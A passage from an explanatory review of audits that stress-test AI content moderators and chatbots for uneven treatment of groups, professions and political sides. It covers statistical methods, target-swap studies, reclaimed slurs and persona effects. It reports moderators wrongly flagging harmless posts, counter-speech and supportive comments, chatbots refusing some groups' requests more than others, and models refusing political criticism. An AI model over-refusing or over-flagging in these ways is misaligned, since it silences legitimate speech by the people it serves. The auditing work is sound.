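The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 66 comparisons, a *p*-value has to be below about 0.0008. The gap between nurses and dentists has a *p*-value of about 0.01 once we allow for the reused sentences, so it misses this threshold, though the unadjusted value of about 0.00004 would meet it. A *p*-value of 0.01 is reasonable evidence if the tester had planned to compare nurses with dentists, but weak evidence if they chose that gap because it was the largest of 66. A tester can avoid much of the problem by writing down a few comparisons before the run, such as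 professions against demographic groups, and treating any others as leads to check with new sentences.

### When a tester can report "no gap"

A *p*-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a moderator is even-handed, because the test may have been too small to detect a gap. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The tester decides how large a gap would matter, say 5 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of +5 or more and a gap of −5 or less. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5.

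Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the moderator flagged only the nurse version in 20 and only the dentist version in another 20. The observed gap is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −5.2 to +5.2 points, so the result narrowly fails. The tester would need about 685 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero.

The set of 480 texts contains only 40 pairs for any two targets. If 20% of those pairs get different verdicts, the 90% interval for the gap extends about 12 points either way, which is too wide to support a claim of "no gap" between two specific targets, such as nurses and dentists.

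A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In the version with 20,000 pairs, the 90% interval is about 0.10 to 0.22 points, which excludes zero but is well within the 5-point limit.

A site can base its limit on the consequences of a gap. If it receives 1,000 comments a day about each target, with a similar mix to the test, a 5-point gap means 50 more flags a day for one target than for the other. Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a limit use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect, but this is a poor choice for auditing a moderator because the smallest test would get the widest limit.

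## Results across demographic groups, occupations and ideologies

Most published target-swap tests compare a few demographic groups. Two cover far more kinds of target, including ideologies, social classes and levels of education. In the larger of these, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) fitted the decision boundaries described earlier and found large differences in score between targets, but interpreting these differences takes some care.

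### Seven systems and 125 groups

Each hostile sentence in the study starts with "all" or "some", followed by a group and a phrase such as "are evil" or "are a drain on the system". Most then add one of 25 milder endings (such as "and we can't let them continue unchecked"), 25 endings that call for the group's destruction, or 20 calls to action (such as burning down a building). Including the version with no ending, each phrase has 71 versions. There are 7,668 hostile sentences for each group, or 958,500 in total. The set also includes 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral sentences, for a total of about 1.3 million.

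The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but 2 × 125 × 55 × 71 is 976,250. With 54 phrases, the product is exactly 958,500, and the figure of 7,668 per group also fits. The error doesn't affect the comparisons, since every group still gets the same sentences.

The sentence endings matter more. Only 108 of each group's 7,668 sentences are plain insults with nothing added, and 63% contain a call for destruction or a call to action. The averages therefore reflect very extreme text, and the gaps for ordinary rudeness could be quite different.

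Fasching and Lelkes ran the sentences through OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, Perspective, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They asked the language models to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and indicate whether it needed flagging. They gave no definition of hate speech, to see what each model already classified as such. They first tested ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers hardly changed between prompts.

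These are the average scores for hostile sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all seven systems:

| Category | Names tested | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 20 | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 9 | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 13 | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disabilities | 13 | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Immigration status | 6 | 0.686 | 0.270 |
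| Age | 5 | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Class | 10 | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Education | 9 | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Ideology | 17 | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Interest groups | 12 | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Hate rules usually protect the categories at the top of the table but not most of those at the bottom. A hate rule would require a gap in roughly this direction, whereas a rule against insulting anyone would not. The language models received no rule, so the table can't show how much of the gap is a fault.

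### What the category averages contain

The study's 125 group names include both neutral terms and slurs. The appendix lists them without sorting them into categories, but most are easy to place. In the three categories with the highest averages, slurs appear to make up five of the eight names for sexual orientation, six of the nine for gender and about three-quarters of the 20 for race. Only one of the 13 names for religion is a slur.

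A sentence with a slur is harsher than the same sentence with a neutral name, so the difference between race and religion may have little to do with how the systems treat them. Comparing religion with ideology is fairer, and that gap is still 0.18. But the list of ideologies mixes Nazis and fascists with liberals and conservatives, so the average doesn't describe how the systems treat any one ideology.

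The occupation average of 0.696 is the least informative figure in the table. By elimination, the three names it covers seem to be "prostitutes", "sex workers" and a derogatory word for the same people, so it is not evidence about other workers, such as dentists or electricians.

The class category has a similar problem, because it combines "poor people" and "beggars" with "rich people" and "one-percenters". Its average of 0.576 could hide a large gap between poor and rich in either direction.

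Some of the hostile phrases also fit certain groups better than others. "Need to go back to where they came from" and "are taking jobs from us" are familiar attacks on immigrants but make little sense against Lutherans or Ivy League students. Part of the gap between the immigration status and education categories may therefore come from the phrases. It would help to know how harsh human readers find each version. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers have begun comparing the systems' results with human judgements.

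### Differences between systems and gaps within them

Fasching and Lelkes emphasise how far the systems disagree about the same text. Two of their examples are "woke people" and "Christians". The last column below subtracts one from the other:

| System | Woke people | Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
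| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

The moderators' highest and lowest scores differ by 0.526 for "woke people" and by 0.382 for "Christians". These gaps are a good reason for a site to test a moderator before adopting it, but they overstate the disagreement a little because the scores measure different things. The endpoints return a confidence, the language models rate severity, and Perspective scores toxicity. The thresholds also differ, so OpenAI's endpoint flags a score of 0.5 while Mistral's passes it.

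OpenAI's endpoint has the largest gap between the two targets, at 0.397, more than three times the next largest. Its average score for "woke people" is only just above its boundary of about 0.40, so it probably passes many of those sentences while flagging most of the ones about Christians. The difference in flags is uncertain because the paper gives average scores for these groups rather than flag rates.

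Whether OpenAI's gap is a fault depends on which of its scores the researchers used. OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion but not ideology, so it requires a large gap in the hate score, but a gap in the harassment score would violate the rule. The paper mentions "hate and harassment scores" as one company's term, but doesn't explain how it combined the two.

Mistral's endpoint has the opposite problem. It treats Christians and woke people evenly, with almost identical scores, even though its hate category rule should produce a gap between them too.

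Mistral's moderation endpoint also looks very consistent by the paper's measures. The middle half of its scores fall within a range only 0.014 wide, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's. But its scores average 0.943 across all the hostile sentences, which leaves them almost no room to vary. The sentences run from "All Boomers are too sensitive" to demands for extermination, and a moderator that could tell them apart would have a wide spread of scores. OpenAI's wide spread therefore doesn't show that its decisions are less consistent, though Fasching and Lelkes treat it as a sign that they are.

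Decision boundaries are a second source of unevenness in the general language models. Mistral Large began flagging at about 0.4 for both "Christians" and "woke people", so any difference in flags between those two would have to come from the scores. For slurs against Black people, its boundary was above 0.6. Taken at face value, this means Mistral Large requires a higher score to flag a sentence with a slur, which is the reverse of what Claude and GPT-4o do. However, Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing pejorative terms, so the boundary describes only the sentences it scored, which may not be typical.

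### Praise as a control

The positive sentences, such as "All Lutherans are great people", are harmless controls. Most systems scored them below 0.02 on average when the name wasn't a slur, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. An average of 0.1 could mean that a system scores one sentence in ten near 1 or that it scores all of them about 0.1, and only the first would lead to wrongful flags.

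Some individual results are more worrying. Perspective gave praise of "stupid people" an average score of 0.596, probably because of the word "stupid". Mistral's endpoint averaged more than 0.1 for praise of blind people, white-collar workers and Republicans.

Mistral's endpoint also scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored both at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives. That is debatable, since many platforms forbid praise of hate groups and would want "All white nationalists are great people" flagged. The result still shows that Mistral's endpoint reacts strongly to the group's name, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

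The systems' scores again differed widely for praise that contained a slur. For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint were between 0.018 and 0.142. The higher scores are easier to defend here, because a civility rule would normally forbid the slur however kind the rest of the sentence is.

### An early test of OpenAI's filter

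The other wide-ranging test, Rozado's older *Danger in the Machine* (2023), examined the moderation filter that OpenAI was using in January 2023, soon after it released ChatGPT. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences for each group. The sentences were insults without calls for violence, so they resemble ordinary rude comments more than most of Fasching and Lelkes's sentences do. Rozado recorded only the filter's score for hate.

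| Comparison | Higher scores for insults to | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | women | 0.078 |
| Liberals and conservatives, eight names | liberals | 0.066 |
| Democrats and Republicans, four names | Democrats | 0.024 |

The effect size is the share of the variation in scores that the group name accounts for:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Whether a sentence was about women or men explains 7.8% of the variation, and the adjectives and templates explain the rest. With two groups of equal size, 7.8% corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Neither figure measures how often the filter would flag one version of a sentence and pass the other.

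The two political figures are harder to interpret because each side has several names. "Liberals" and "leftists" got different scores, and the 0.066 includes that difference as well as the one between left and right. The choice of name also mattered a lot in Rozado's ranking of 78 names, where "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth. "Right-wing people" ranked slightly above "leftists", although left-wing names usually scored higher than their direct counterparts.

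Rozado argues that the filter tended to protect groups that left-leaning people regard as disadvantaged, but notes some exceptions. Insults to elderly, poor and less educated people got relatively low scores, though many people consider these groups vulnerable. Insults to liberals and Democrats, who are not generally seen as disadvantaged, scored higher than insults to their opponents.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the 2023 filter was following a list like the one in OpenAI's definition of hate, which includes traits such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but not age, income or education. If so, the rule required high scores for disabled people and low ones for poor people, and giving poor people more protection would mean changing the rule. But the list can't explain the gap between women and men, who have the same standing under it, or the one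 between liberals and conservatives, whom it doesn't cover. Those two gaps are contrary to the rule, and they are the more important part of Rozado's result.

The paper's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, has an interest in the subject. It is an American think tank that promotes "economic choice and individual responsibility", and Rozado's paper ends with policy recommendations, including that AI systems should stay neutral on most contested questions of value. That is a reason to check the work, which is easier because Rozado published the test data. He also reports similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives. The direction of the gaps is therefore credible for that filter at that time.

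Rozado's result may not hold now, because OpenAI has moved to a newer moderation model built on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Rozado's test on the newer model. Fasching and Lelkes tested it, and the groups they covered include men, women, liberals and conservatives, but they discuss in detail only the results for other groups.

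Anyone repeating the test should use real comments as well as templates. OpenAI trained a version of its moderation model on artificial sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish", with a demographic group or a random object as the subject, according to its *omni moderation information for developers*. A model trained on thousands of such sentences may treat template insults differently from insults that people actually write. Instructions also affect the results from general language models. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that giving a larger model a left-wing or right-wing persona makes it more sensitive to abuse of that side.

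### Police officers, teachers, doctors and journalists

No published study seems to have tested whether AI moderators treat the same criticism alike when it is about police officers, teachers, doctors or journalists, so claims that they are soft or hard on criticism of police officers appear to be untested. The closest results come from Fasching and Lelkes, who included three terms for sex workers, and HateCheck, which includes sentences about artists and other unprotected groups. Neither compares one occupation with another.

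This is a pity, because professions would make an unusually clear test. Most hate rules and a general civility rule require no gap in treatment between, for example, nurses and police officers, so a tester could interpret the result without first settling which groups deserve extra protection.

Writing each of the 20 sentences described earlier once with "all" and once with "some" for each of the four professions would give 160 texts. That is enough for a pilot, though only a large gap would show up clearly. The sentences would need to be chosen carefully, since "slow to respond" is a much more serious complaint about police officers or doctors than about journalists.

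### Contempt for poor people

Researchers have studied class more, but mostly to see whether moderators recognise contempt for poor people at all. Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023), in *Aporophobia*, examined nine widely used English datasets of toxic comments and argue that they are unsuitable for detecting this contempt. The datasets contain too few examples about poor people, and annotators often didn't recognise implicit contempt as harmful. A classifier trained on such data would be unlikely to learn to recognise it.

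*Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 1,816 tweets that mention poor or homeless people. The researchers labelled 520 as expressing contempt, 723 as describing or criticising other people's contempt, and the rest as neither. Two existing models for detecting toxicity and hate did badly at finding the contempt. Models that the researchers trained or prompted for the task did only moderately well. The best scored 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms with misses and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.63.

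The best model also put more than half of the "neither" tweets into one of the other two classes. One tweet reported that the director of a homeless shelter had been arrested for dealing opioids, and the model classed it as contempt for poor people. A site that used such a model to protect poor people would remove news about homelessness as well as insults.

An AI moderator can do badly on this dataset without under-moderating, because most of the posts don't break platforms' rules, as Curto and colleagues point out. One of their examples, "Poor people tend to abuse alcohol", demeans a group and so would break a broad civility rule, but not a hate rule that doesn't mention income. The study also has no matched sentences about other groups, so it can't measure a gap in how moderators treat different groups.

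The best available evidence on rich and poor targets is still Rozado's ranking, where "poor people" came 56th of 78, "rich people" 64th and "wealthy people" last. The 2023 filter scored insults to the poor somewhat higher than the same insults to the rich, and both far below insults to disabled people.

### When a hate rule catches ordinary insults

All the results so far come from artificial sentences or small samples. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 540,000 ordinary tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three people label each one according to Twitter's hate policy. They then ran several classifiers on the tweets and examined the ones with the highest hate scores.

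Offensive tweets, which used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group, were the largest source of false hate flags. On average across eight languages, they made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found a share of 32.3% among the 50 highest-scoring tweets for each language and country. In English, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the very highest-scoring tweets.

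HateCheck's sentence about artists showed that classifiers could confuse ordinary insults with hate. This confusion matters more in real traffic because hate is rare there. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments, of which 30 are hateful and 600 insult someone the hate rule doesn't protect. A moderator that flags 80% of the hateful comments and 10% of the insults has a 70-point gap in the direction the rule requires. But it flags 24 hateful comments and 60 insults, so even if it flags nothing else, 71% of its flags are wrong.

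The researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, giving it a definition of hate speech and telling it to classify text that was merely offensive as non-hateful. It found most of the hate speech, but most of the text it flagged was still not hateful. The researchers broke down errors only for the classifiers, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1 also confused insults with hate.

These figures describe what would happen if software made every decision. Twitter itself removed very little. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and they were at most 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to choose which tweets people review, because half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. Human reviewers could then separate attacks on protected groups from ordinary insults.

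On a forum with a general civility rule, many of the flags that the study counts as wrong would be correct. The study also treats offensive tweets as a single class, without separating insults to politicians, professions and companies. Its results therefore show that classifiers wrongly flag many insults aimed at unprotected targets, but not for which of those targets they do so most often.

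## Wrongful removals and missed abuse, by demographic group

A moderator can be too strict and too lenient about the same group. Suppose it flags comments mostly for containing the word "Catholics." It will flag "Catholics organised our street party" and pass "That incense lot would sell their own grandmothers." Catholics then see harmless comments about themselves removed and still have to read the insults.

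The table compares invented results for this moderator on comments about Catholics and Lutherans, under a rule against insulting either group. It covers 100 insulting and 100 harmless comments about each.

| | Catholics | Lutherans |
|---|---|---|
| Insults missed | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 40 | 10 |
| All comments flagged | 100 | 100 |

The moderator flags 50% of the comments about each group, so the enforcement gap is zero, but it makes four times as many mistakes about Catholics as about Lutherans. It is right about 60% of the comments on Catholics and 90% of those on Lutherans, so its overall accuracy of 75% does not match its accuracy for either group.

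An average can also hide which kind of mistake a service makes. Hartmann and colleagues audited OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, and services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless, and compared eight groups. One dataset was ToxiGen, in which a language model wrote statements about minorities, including prejudiced ones that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective and Google's service were almost equally accurate on it:

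| Service | Accuracy | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.6% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| Google | 62.7% | 35.5% | 39.1% |

Perspective and Google's service have similar accuracy but make different kinds of errors, which a site comparing only accuracy would miss. On texts like these, Perspective would leave up three-quarters of the abuse, and Google's service would flag two in five harmless comments.

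### Abuse without slurs

To find out which words caused the mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "jews", made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, probably because those words appear so often in abusive training examples. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the scores of the hateful texts that the services missed.

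The researchers also read 1,086 of the missed texts. Depending on the service, they classed 19% to 28% as implicit hate, such as sarcasm or stereotypes, and another 8% to 15% as abuse that used an unfamiliar name for the group. They judged that 7% to 12% weren't hateful, so some of the apparent misses are labeling errors in the datasets. Fasching and Lelkes's test of 125 groups couldn't have revealed the problem with unnamed targets, because every sentence in it named the group.

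AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers to people who run live chats, missed most of the hateful comments in a test run in December 2024 and January 2025. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets through chats on private streams and recorded which ones AutoMod held back. With every discrimination filter at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall and only 6.8% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate.

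They then took 110 offensive but slur-free comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod blocked all 110. A stricter response to the new versions is reasonable because they are worse, but the originals were demeaning too.

Reliance on slurs also protects some groups more than others. Some messages never reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch blocks certain words across the whole site. When Shukla and colleagues switched off the filter for race and religion, this sitewide block accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that Twitch still caught, compared with 6.1% for hate against Jewish people and 8.6% for hate against Muslims. The researchers attribute the difference to one notorious slur. If Twitch blocks a group's best-known slur, the group gets extra protection, but only from messages that use that word.

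These results don't describe automated moderation in general. Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, which were better than AutoMod at catching hate. Twitch may use a simpler system because live chat needs almost instant decisions.

### Harmless comments that get flagged

Google's service produced the most extreme result in the five-service audit. Hartmann and colleagues gave it 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and it flagged 385. A forum that removed everything the service flagged would therefore have deleted at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

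In a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts, the share that only mentioned a group neutrally ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft's service. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, in which someone criticises a hateful remark. Removing counter-speech harms the group because it removes a defence of the group while the original remark may still be up.

AutoMod flagged many supportive comments too. Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write sentences that used them in an educational or encouraging way. One was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering context, but AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Those rates apply only to phrases chosen because they were sensitive, some of which contain swear words. Across the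 four datasets, AutoMod flagged about 16% of harmless comments.

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) examined only wrongful flags and the reasons for them. They ran about 568,000 texts through Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Google's service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Most were online comments. The other 23,722 were longer, mainly summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a flag on a summary as wrongful if the film or episode was rated suitable for young teenagers.

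The category of wrongful flags varied by group. Systems were unusually likely to flag texts about disabled people as self-harm, texts about LGBT people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. They also flagged texts about straight people as sexual. A tester who recorded only the hate score would miss many of the wrongful flags on texts about disability, so it is worth saving the score for every category.

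The study's main measure is a ratio:

speech suppression for a group = wrongful flag rate for texts about the group / wrongful flag rate for all texts

For services that return scores, the researchers used median scores instead of flag rates. A ratio of 1 means that the group fares no worse than average. The highest ratio was 5.05, for OpenAI's flags on the longer texts about men. Claude's highest was 2.96, also for longer texts about men. Despite its lower ratio, Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable longer texts about men, compared with roughly 15% for OpenAI's endpoint, because Claude wrongly flagged more of the longer texts overall (about 8%, compared with about 3%).

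OpenAI's result for men may come more from the content of the films than from the word "men". On template sentences that differed only in the group named, OpenAI's ratio for men was zero. Films about men may contain more violence, the most common theme in the wrongly flagged summaries. For LGBT people, the ratio on the templates was 3.59, so the words themselves seem to matter in that case.

Google's results are harder to interpret because some of its categories, such as "Health" and "Religion & Belief", are topics rather than offences. Proebsting and colleagues used each text's highest score in any category, so Google's ratio of 3.58 for longer texts about non-Christian religions could partly reflect the service correctly recognising the subject.

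### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes reclaim a slur for their own group, using it with affection or pride. A moderator that reacts mainly to the slur will remove those posts while leaving up insults that don't contain one. Chance and Chang tested this on 300 social media posts. A third contained a slur against Black people, a third an anti-gay slur and a third a sexist insult. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

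The audit tested four general language models (GPT-4o and three small downloadable ones), four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective. It measured their agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the sexist insult and worst on the slur against Black people, where only Llama 3.1 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04.

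Systems built for moderation did no better, as a group, than general models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. OpenAI's endpoint often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but gave hate scores close to zero to many posts that used the sexist insult to demean women.

Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit. But the sentence also lowered the model's scores for derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts. For the slur against Black people, the two reductions were almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.15. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient about slurs in general, so a site that made this change would keep more reclaimed posts but probably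 miss more abuse.

Not every disagreement with the community's labels should be treated as a fault. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but a moderator usually doesn't know who wrote a post. Some rules also forbid a slur no matter who uses it, and ShieldGemma's standard policy explicitly names racial slurs. Flagging a reclaimed use is correct under such a rule. The language models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle context better.

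### Which groups fare worst

Findings on which groups are better protected vary between audits and within the same audit. Shukla and colleagues report that AutoMod missed 98% of hate against mentally disabled people on some datasets. In their combined results, however, mentally disabled people were among the better-protected groups, along with men and Black people.

The figure depends heavily on which texts are tested. AutoMod's disability filter caught 44.2% of the relevant hate in DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, and 22.4% in SBIC, a collection of social media posts. In ToxiGen it caught only 2.9%, and the other three discrimination filters caught between 3.9% and 6.6%. The 98% therefore reflects AutoMod's weakness on implicit abuse more than any particular weakness on abuse of mentally disabled people.

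The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking of groups. Hartmann and colleagues calculated, for each group, how often a service gives a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. On Civil Comments, a large set of online comments, OpenAI's endpoint did so 72% of the time for LGBTQ people, the lowest rate among eight groups. On HateXplain, which contains shorter posts, its rate for LGBTQ people was 95%, the highest among six groups.

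Error rates also depend on the score threshold a site sets for flagging text. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hate in ToxiGen, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one 82.9% of the time. Many of the hateful texts must have scored above most of the harmless ones but below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also wrongly flagged more harmless texts. An audit that counts misses and one that compares scores can therefore reach different conclusions about the same service.

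Perspective's ranking also depends on which error an audit measures. It did best in Proebsting and colleagues' study of wrongful flags, where its highest ratio was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people. In the five-service audit, it was among the worst at detecting implicit hate. A site choosing a moderator would need both results.

Some of the remaining differences arise because the audits took place at different times. Hartmann and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's endpoint in 2024 that has since shut down, and Chance and Chang tested its successor. Any disagreement between the two audits' results for OpenAI could come from the change in model.

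Some findings recur in both audits. Proebsting and colleagues found that all five systems were harder on acceptable texts about non-Christian religions than on comparable texts, and Hartmann and colleagues found over-moderation of texts about Muslims and Jewish people. Both found over-moderation of texts about LGBT people. Because both audits used Jigsaw's comments and template sentences, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data, but it is still sensible to include these groups in a new test.

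### Refusals to write about a group

Chatbots' refusals suggest another ranking of groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* combined 800 harmful requests with 41 groups to make 32,800 prompts. One prompt was a request for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't have important jobs in technology companies. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each responded to every prompt once.

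| | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | transgender men and women | men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

The same request was more likely to succeed against some groups than others, except that GPT-4o showed no clear difference by gender. Since only the group's name changed, the models' safety training evidently responds to the target as well as to the request. This is a reason to suspect that the same models also moderate comments unevenly, and testers can use the results to decide which group swaps to try first.

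The refusal rates can't be used to measure over-moderation, because every request was harmful and refusing was always correct. They are also a poor guide to missed abuse. In some cases, a model wrote the prejudiced text but attached a warning about stereotypes, so it had detected the problem and might well flag the same text if someone else posted it.

The chatbots refused to attack Mexicans more consistently than any other nationality. Yet when Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for Latino people with words for white people, most of the commercial moderation services gave the Latino versions lower hate scores, and the audit found that abuse of Latino people was relatively likely to get through. The results don't conflict, because the chatbots and the moderation services are different systems, but anyone predicting the moderation results from the refusals would have expected the opposite.

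## Results for parties, governments and other institutions

Swapping one party for its rival should give a clear result, because hardly any rule protects one party more than another. Rozado did this with OpenAI's 2023 filter and found that insults to Democrats scored higher than insults to Republicans. Some newer studies instead test whether a model's verdicts on abuse change when it plays a left-wing or right-wing character.

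### Political abuse judged in character

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* includes a test on 688 Reddit posts that abuse political groups. The researchers started with 200,000 invented personas and had each model answer a 62-question political quiz as each persona. They kept the personas with politically extreme answers, then had each model judge the posts in character. The table shows the percentage of posts that two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 flagged as hateful.

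| Target of the abuse | Larger model, left personas | Larger model, right personas | Smaller model, left personas | Smaller model, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Communists | 68.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Democrats | 64.9 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 41.5 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2 | 41.4 | 60.5 | 42.0 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
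| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 | 56.2 | 42.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B both tended to protect their persona's own side. With left-wing personas, the smaller Llama model flagged more abuse of every target, as if the persona had lowered its threshold for flagging abuse.

Within a row, each model's left and right personas judged the same posts, so the difference between their judgments is the effect of the persona. Differences down a column are not enforcement gaps, because each target has a different set of posts and some sets may be harsher than others.

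Giving a model a political persona can change how its flag rates for two targets compare. The larger model's flag rate for abuse of liberals was 6.5 percentage points higher than for abuse of right-wingers with left-wing personas, and 24.9 points lower with right-wing personas. Neither gap is a fair comparison of the two targets, but the posts were the same for both sets of personas, so the 31.4-point shift comes from the persona.

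The dataset labels all 688 posts as hateful, so the test measures only how often models miss abuse. It can't show whether a model in character would also remove fair criticism of its own side. The label is also broader than many sites' rules, since neither Meta's nor YouTube's hate rule lists political parties.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the effect of the personas. On 10,000 other posts, from a dataset about demographic groups, Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. All of the larger Llama's personas agreed on only 25 of the 688 political posts.

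A site has little reason to give its moderator a political persona, but a policy prompt that begins by describing a conservative or socialist community might have a similar effect. The site could check by running the same comments through the moderator with and without that description.

Small models may respond less to a persona than larger ones do. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had models judge political tweets in three languages while playing four political personas. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave "offensive" the higher probability in 2,621 of 3,564 cases (about 74%). It leaned toward "offensive" even when playing a persona that downplays offensiveness.

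*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared ordinary models with "uncensored" ones, which have had little safety training, on hate speech. On a strict measure of accuracy, the ordinary models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Political personas also swayed the uncensored models more easily, although some people hope such models will judge more neutrally because nobody has taught them what to disapprove of. Both kinds did badly on irony, were overconfident, and were more accurate for some target groups than for others.

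The difference in accuracy is less certain than the paper's conclusion might suggest. In a 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim put the ordinary models at 78.7%, so the lead shrank from 14.6 points to 4.9 between versions. They now attribute it to the models as deployed rather than to safety training alone, which is sensible because two models can differ in many other ways. Resistance to personas isn't evidence of neutrality either, because a model could judge insults to one party more strictly whatever persona it was given.

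### What models will write about governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests ten models from six companies, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta's platforms should allow. Meta set up the trust that funds it, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The four targets in each place were a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. The researchers gave the models seven requests about each target, five times each. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick),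 three for an opinion, and two for content that justified or satirised violence.

All the requests were in English and came from Australia in March 2026. The researchers used APIs and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. They collected 13,524 responses and counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or avoided the task, for example by writing a limerick that contained no criticism.

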